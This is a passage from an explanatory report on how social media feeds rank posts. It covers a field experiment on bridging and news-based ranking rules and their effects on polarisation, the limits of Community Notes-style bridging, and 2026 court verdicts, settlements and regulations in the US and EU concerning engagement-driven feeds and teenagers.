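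Two of the rules only changed the order of posts and comments. "Uprank Bridging" favoured those that software rated as compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also penalised insults, threats and moral outrage. The other three changed which posts people saw:

- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations about a party, such as a Democrat opposing reparations for slavery.
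- "Diverse Approval" replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- "Add News" inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The table gives each rule's effect compared with the control group. Polarisation and reported experience are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

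| Rule | Affective polarisation | Reported experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

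Each rule was tested on only about 1,300 to 1,450 participants, too few to detect small effects reliably. The researchers had therefore planned to pool all five groups and compare them with the control group, which was about twice as large as any one of them. The pooled comparison tests whether feeds designed by informed researchers reduce polarisation on average, but not which design is best. The differences between the five rules' effects on polarisation could be due to chance.

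All five estimates point towards less polarisation, which the team finds encouraging. They are weaker evidence than five independent results, because the team compared every rule with the same control group. If that group happened to become a little more hostile, all five rules would appear to reduce polarisation.

The new rankings had a small pooled effect, narrowing the average gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees, from about 40. That reduction equals about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, but it is significant only at the 10% level. The effect on the broader index, which also covers friendships across party lines, is significant at the usual 5% level.

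About half of the fall in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, although neither half was statistically significant on its own. Someone who thinks worse of both parties counts as less polarised than before, but that is not quite what Ovadya and Thorburn mean by trust across divides. General trust in other people, however, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

The researchers found no significant change in wellbeing, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. The wellbeing estimate is precise enough that the trial would probably have detected an improvement as large as the one from leaving Facebook. The estimate for news knowledge is less precise, so the trial could have missed a modest change, but even the group with extra news did not do significantly better.

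### Did people use the platforms less?

Stray and colleagues report that active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. These changes are less trivial as proportions, since participants averaged under six minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit. Active time fell by about 7% on Facebook and rose by about 11% on X.

The pooled time figures should be treated with caution because they match, to within 0.001 minutes, the paper's separate figures for the two reordering rules alone. A simple average of all five rules gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X, and falls of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 minutes on Reddit. The claim that better feeds can increase use of X therefore rests on only some of the rules.

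Diverse Approval, the rule closest to bridging theory, cut time on X by about 17% and did not significantly reduce polarisation. It relied on a language model's predictions of what an average Republican and an average Democrat would like, rather than on anyone's actual approval, and the researchers had not systematically checked those predictions. A platform that used real reactions from both sides, as Community Notes does, might get a different result.

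The drop in reported experience is based on questions about whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes did worst. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests this may be because the team had no chance to test its designs on users first, or because news about the other side is "kind of a downer". Both rules also added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow.

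### Who stayed, and how much of their use changed

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and qualified for the analysis, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January. The groups completed surveys at almost the same rate, so people quitting over unpleasant new feeds probably did not skew the results. The new rankings began only after people had been enrolled for at least two weeks, so those who left in the first week cannot have been reacting to them. The losses still make the sample less typical, because it consists of unusually patient people who were willing to install tracking software.

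The extension worked only on desktop computers. About half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, yet the extension recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes across the three platforms. Most of their scrolling happened on phones or on other sites, where the new rankings did not apply.

### A small gain, or a small role for ranking?

On an optimistic reading, the trial underestimates what a platform could do. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a company applied such rules to everyone, because the rules would also cover phones, less polarised users would share less polarising posts, and politicians and journalists would adapt to what ranks well. One-off exercises meant to reduce polarisation shift the thermometer gap by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect tends to fade, whereas a ranking rule can run indefinitely.

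A sceptic could conclude that critics have blamed ranking for hostility that mostly comes from elsewhere. Six months of redesigned feeds, during an especially bitter American campaign, shifted people by only about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Facebook's 2020 experiments with chronological feeds, fewer reshares and fewer like-minded sources found no significant effect on polarisation.

The Piccardi trial is a rough check on the argument about phones, because its participants agreed to use X only through the website. They spent an average of 44 minutes a day there, about five times as long as people in the larger trial spent on all three platforms. The extension removed nearly all the hostile posts from the treated feeds, but warmth towards the other party rose by only about two degrees. The trial lasted only a week, and a longer one might have found a bigger change. Still, the result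 gives little reason to expect that extending the rules to phones would make the effect several times larger.

The argument about politicians and journalists is harder to dismiss, because experiments on scattered volunteers cannot test it. Facebook's 2018 change showed that parties and publishers notice what a feed rewards, so a feed that rewards agreement across divides could improve what they post. It could also encourage "bridging-bait", posts designed to get the software to rate them as conciliatory. Members of the team are building such feeds for Bluesky, where researchers may be able to observe how people change what they post.

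The evidence so far suggests that ranking can change how people feel about their political opponents. The change would matter across a whole country if it lasted, but it leaves most of the hostility in place.

### What a bridging system can bury

Suppose Note A in the earlier example correctly said that a recount had found no fraud, but right-wing raters rejected it because they believed the election was stolen. The model would treat their disagreement exactly like disagreement over a biased note. DiResta, who supports Community Notes and built a bot to write for it, describes claims of rigged elections as an article of faith for part of the American right. Agreement is hardest to get on claims like these, where corrections are most needed.

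Published notes seem to be accurate. In a study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of X's notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be correct. Community Notes fails mainly by withholding notes that are true but divisive, which leaves readers without a correction. A feed that ranked by the same principle would push down true but divisive posts themselves, including the first report of a scandal that one party wanted to ignore.

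X's model can also fail small groups. It uses only one viewpoint dimension, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, so it measures agreement between two camps. If 3% of raters use wheelchairs, spread evenly across both camps, and only they see why a note about a station's broken lift is helpful, the note fails in both camps, even though no political divide is involved. A minority that forms its own camp does better, because each camp's average counts equally in the simplified formula. A camp with a fifth of the raters can therefore stop the other four-fifths from publishing a note against it.

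Ovadya and Thorburn discuss several of these dangers themselves. People on the left and right may share a prejudice against a third group, and a post that expresses it would appeal to both. Some social change has depended on conflict that most people at the time found unwelcome. A feed that rewards whatever everybody likes may also fill up with pictures of puppies without improving political discussion. Ovadya and Thorburn reply that platforms rarely examine engagement ranking with the same care, and they suggest adding other constraints where agreement is not enough.

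Accuracy is an obvious constraint, since agreement and accuracy did not always go together in Burton's experiment. Add News used a constraint of this kind, choosing outlets for their reliability and political balance, regardless of whether both parties would approve of a particular story. It reduced polarisation at least as much as any rule based on agreement or civility, but its users were the most likely to report a worse experience.

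## What have courts and regulators decided about feeds built for engagement?

A platform has little reason to adopt a ranking rule that leaves its users less satisfied, even if the rule makes them slightly less hostile to each other, so many critics have turned to courts, legislatures and regulators. Most of the resulting cases are about teenagers and concern four features: personalised ranking, infinite scroll, autoplay (which starts the next video automatically) and notifications. Courts have been much more willing to hold companies liable for these features than to order changes to the ranking itself.

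### Two verdicts in two days

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury found that the companies had been negligent, according to Scientific American, and Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the award at $6 million. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July and disputes the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

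The verdict awards money to one plaintiff and doesn't require either company to change its feed. A civil jury only has to decide whether harm to the plaintiff was more likely than not, so the verdict doesn't settle the dispute among researchers over how much social media harms teenagers in general.

A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law. That case was about what Meta had told the public. The judge asked the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who would not have used the platforms if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. They counted 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. A company could avoid this kind of liability by describing its feed honestly, without changing how it ranks posts.

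### What the New Mexico judge found, and what he refused to order

The second part of the New Mexico case dealt more with ranking. The state argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the health or safety of a whole community. A judge who finds a nuisance can order whoever is responsible to reduce it. After a three-week trial without a jury, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled for the state on 6 August. He concluded that Meta designed features to maximise engagement and that these features harm teenagers (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026).

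Arvind Narayanan, testifying as an expert on algorithms, told the court that Meta could optimise for educational goals or users' safety, ask people more often what they value, and measure value over longer periods. A Meta research presentation from 2023 said that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".

The judgment also covers the systems that recommend accounts. In an internal test in 2019, Meta found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for sexual abuse, were teenagers. A system that recommends more of whatever a user engages with will recommend teenagers to these adults unless engineers stop it. The finding is some of the case's clearest evidence against engagement-based recommendation, because the harm comes directly from the match the system makes.

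The evidence on mental health is weaker. One expert, Zachary Ward, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health problem that they would not have had without social media. He estimated that these children were 21% of those with any such problem, which implies that almost half of the age group had one. Ward combined published studies with a 2023 state survey and adjusted for other factors the survey recorded. But a one-off survey can't establish cause, and his estimate doesn't separate Meta's share or the effect of ranking from social media as a whole. The judge also relied on Jean Twenge, a leading advocate of one side of the scientific dispute.

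Biedscheid ordered Meta to create a $567 million fund to address the harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish 567 million fund*. With the jury's penalty, the case could cost the company $942 million. But he ordered no change to the ranking algorithm. He called the state's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. He also thought such orders would probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech and Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. For similar reasons, he ordered no changes to infinite scroll or autoplay.

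His complaint about vagueness is a practical one. A court would struggle to check whether a feed was pursuing what users "truly value", which even the platforms predict poorly, whereas it could easily check whether an app sent a notification at three in the morning. The state could have asked for something more measurable, such as removing replies from the ranking formula for teenagers. Facebook made a similar change when it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. A more precise order would still have faced the objections about speech.

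Competition also influenced the ruling. The judgment says that the remedy should not make Meta's platforms "non-competitive or unfeasible", and notes that more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok daily than use Instagram. Riverfront Times' *New Mexico’s Court Win Over Meta May Have Changed the Game* reports that the judge declined to restrict the feed features partly because Meta's rivals would have kept theirs.

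### The states' settlement with Meta

A larger case went to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children, misleading the public about the risks and illegally collecting data from children under 13. The trial was due to last until October, but Meta settled with 51 attorneys general on 26 August without admitting wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day, making it enforceable in court.

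Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion under a multistate settlement over alleged harm to minors. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that about $5 billion of this depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

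The table gives the settlement's main terms for users under 18. It draws on the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and on a summary by EPIC, an American privacy group.

| Feature | What changes for teenagers |
|---|---|
| Personalised ranking | Stays on, but they can switch to a non-personalised, chronological feed |
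| Autoplay | Stays on, but they can turn it off |
| Infinite scroll | No change |
| Notifications | Off by default from 10pm to 7am and during school hours |
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | Two hours a day in total, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Use at night | Blocked from midnight to 6am, unless a parent lifts the block |
| Like counts | Hidden |

If rivals accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10pm to 7am. Parents can also set their children's accounts to show the chronological feed or turn off autoplay by default.

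These terms mostly restrict how long teenagers use the apps and leave the ranking unchanged. In New Mexico, the top 1% of teenagers by time spent on Facebook used it for at least 290 minutes a day, so the limit would cut each of these teenagers' use by at least 170 minutes a day. A girl who spends 90 minutes a day on Instagram will see the same posts in the same order as before, unless she or her parents choose otherwise.

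Few teenagers are likely to switch feeds, because most people keep the default settings. The settlement uses defaults for time limits and notifications, where they will have a large effect, but makes the chronological feed optional. Meetali Jain, who runs the campaign group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that the agreement relies too much on parents and does too little about "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms".

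According to the Daily Journal, Gonzalez Rogers called the settlement "an excellent way to resolve these issues", but asked how it would work for teenagers whose parents are unwilling or unable to supervise them, and worried about ways around the controls. Limits on one company could also achieve little by themselves, because teenagers may move to other apps, as Meta predicts and as people who left Instagram in the 2020 deactivation experiment did. That is a reasonable argument for the payments that depend on Meta's rivals, although it also serves Meta's interests.

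An independent auditor with access to internal data will check whether Meta complies, but the auditor's recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. If so, researchers will miss an unusually good chance to learn what happens when millions of teenagers use a platform less.

Because the case settled, the court never decided whether Meta's design broke the law. Other cases have also settled. In May, weeks before what would have been the first trial of its kind, Meta settled with a Kentucky school district that wanted social media companies to pay the costs of a mental health crisis among its pupils, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). YouTube, Snap and TikTok had already settled with the district. In October, Meta settled with a teenager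 during a trial over her claims that its platforms had caused her depression and eating disorders, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The states' settlement doesn't cover claims by individuals and school districts, and another district's trial is due to begin in February.

### California's law on personalised feeds

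California has gone further by regulating ranking itself. SB 976, enacted in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this broadly as a feed that selects or orders other users' posts based on information about the user or the user's device. There are exceptions, such as for posts from accounts the user has asked to see. A 15-year-old could therefore still have a chronological feed of friends' posts, but would need a parent's permission for one that learns from what they watch.

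The definition of an addictive feed depends on whether the feed is personalised, not on whether it is optimised for engagement. A feed that used a teenager's survey answers to find posts they would value on reflection could count as addictive, while one that showed everyone the same infuriating but popular posts might not. The law would change the ranking that many minors see, but it doesn't specify what companies should optimise for instead, and parents can restore the original feed.

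NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law as a restriction on speech. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, let the rule on feeds stand but blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default. Another attempt to block the law failed in August 2026. Until the end of 2026, the rule on feeds applies only when a platform knows that a user is a minor. From January 2027, platforms must take reasonable steps to find out.

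The Ninth Circuit reasoned that an algorithm that promotes a platform's own message is probably speech, while one that gives users what their behaviour suggests they want probably isn't. Which description fits a particular feed depends on how it works, and the court did not decide whether feeds in general are speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court had held that platforms exercise a protected right when they choose and arrange posts according to their own standards, but it left open whether the same is true of feeds that "respond solely to how users act online".

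Real feeds have features of both categories. X's formula mostly predicts what each user will do, but X chooses the weights. A company that says its feed expresses its own judgement will find it harder to deny responsibility for what the feed promotes, whereas saying that the feed only gives people what they want weakens the company's claim that it is speech. A bridging feed, designed to promote civil discussion, would have a better claim to protection than one ranked purely by engagement.

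### Is liability for design really liability for speech?

The main objection to these cases is that nobody gets hooked on infinite scroll alone. A feed's appeal and any harm it does depend on the posts, almost all of which are lawful speech. A company that has to pay damages when a feed is too compelling may respond by removing anything risky, including posts that help teenagers recover from eating disorders. Critics also argue that the evidence of harm is too disputed to justify this loss of speech.

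Some people who dislike Meta also have concerns about the verdicts. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but questions the celebrations. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports a similar concern among some observers of the settlement, who think the states won terms that would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them. For example, Meta has agreed to hide like counts from teenagers, although the Ninth Circuit blocked California from requiring much the same thing.

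The states reply that they are suing over the company's own conduct. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it targeted what Meta did "in designing and maintaining its products", and the court rejected Meta's claim that Section 230 protected it from liability. On the states' view, a product can be defective regardless of the content it carries, and a judge can assess its design without objecting to any particular post.

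This reply is strongest for false statements about safety, which are the company's own words. It is also fairly strong for notifications, because a phone that buzzes at three in the morning can wake a child whatever the message says. It is weaker for infinite scroll and autoplay, which affect how people receive posts but do little harm if the posts are dull. It is weakest for ranking, because requiring a company to rank posts differently changes which posts people see.

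But a restriction can ignore content and still limit speech substantially. A teenager who reaches a two-hour limit can't read political news or watch prank videos, whereas a rule about ranking might leave both available and change only their positions. American remedies have mostly restricted time because time limits are easier to write and enforce, but they don't necessarily interfere less with speech.

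### Europe's power over the recommender system

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates large platforms' recommender systems directly. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these platforms must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to children, elections and people's wellbeing. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, and the act lists changing recommender systems as one option. They must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's behaviour or characteristics. Unlike the settlement's chronological feed, this version must be available to adults too, but the act doesn't make it the default.

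In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act. The finding covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender system. In the Commission's view, TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and change its recommender system. It issued preliminary findings against Meta in July.

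A preliminary finding resembles a formal accusation. The company can examine the evidence and reply, and may offer binding commitments to end the case. It can be fined for breaking the act only after a final decision that it did so. The fine can be up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

If the Commission made TikTok change its recommender system, it would be doing what the New Mexico judge refused to do, and it would face the same problem of defining compliance. TikTok could, for example, give watch time less weight and still rank videos by how likely people are to like, share and comment on them.
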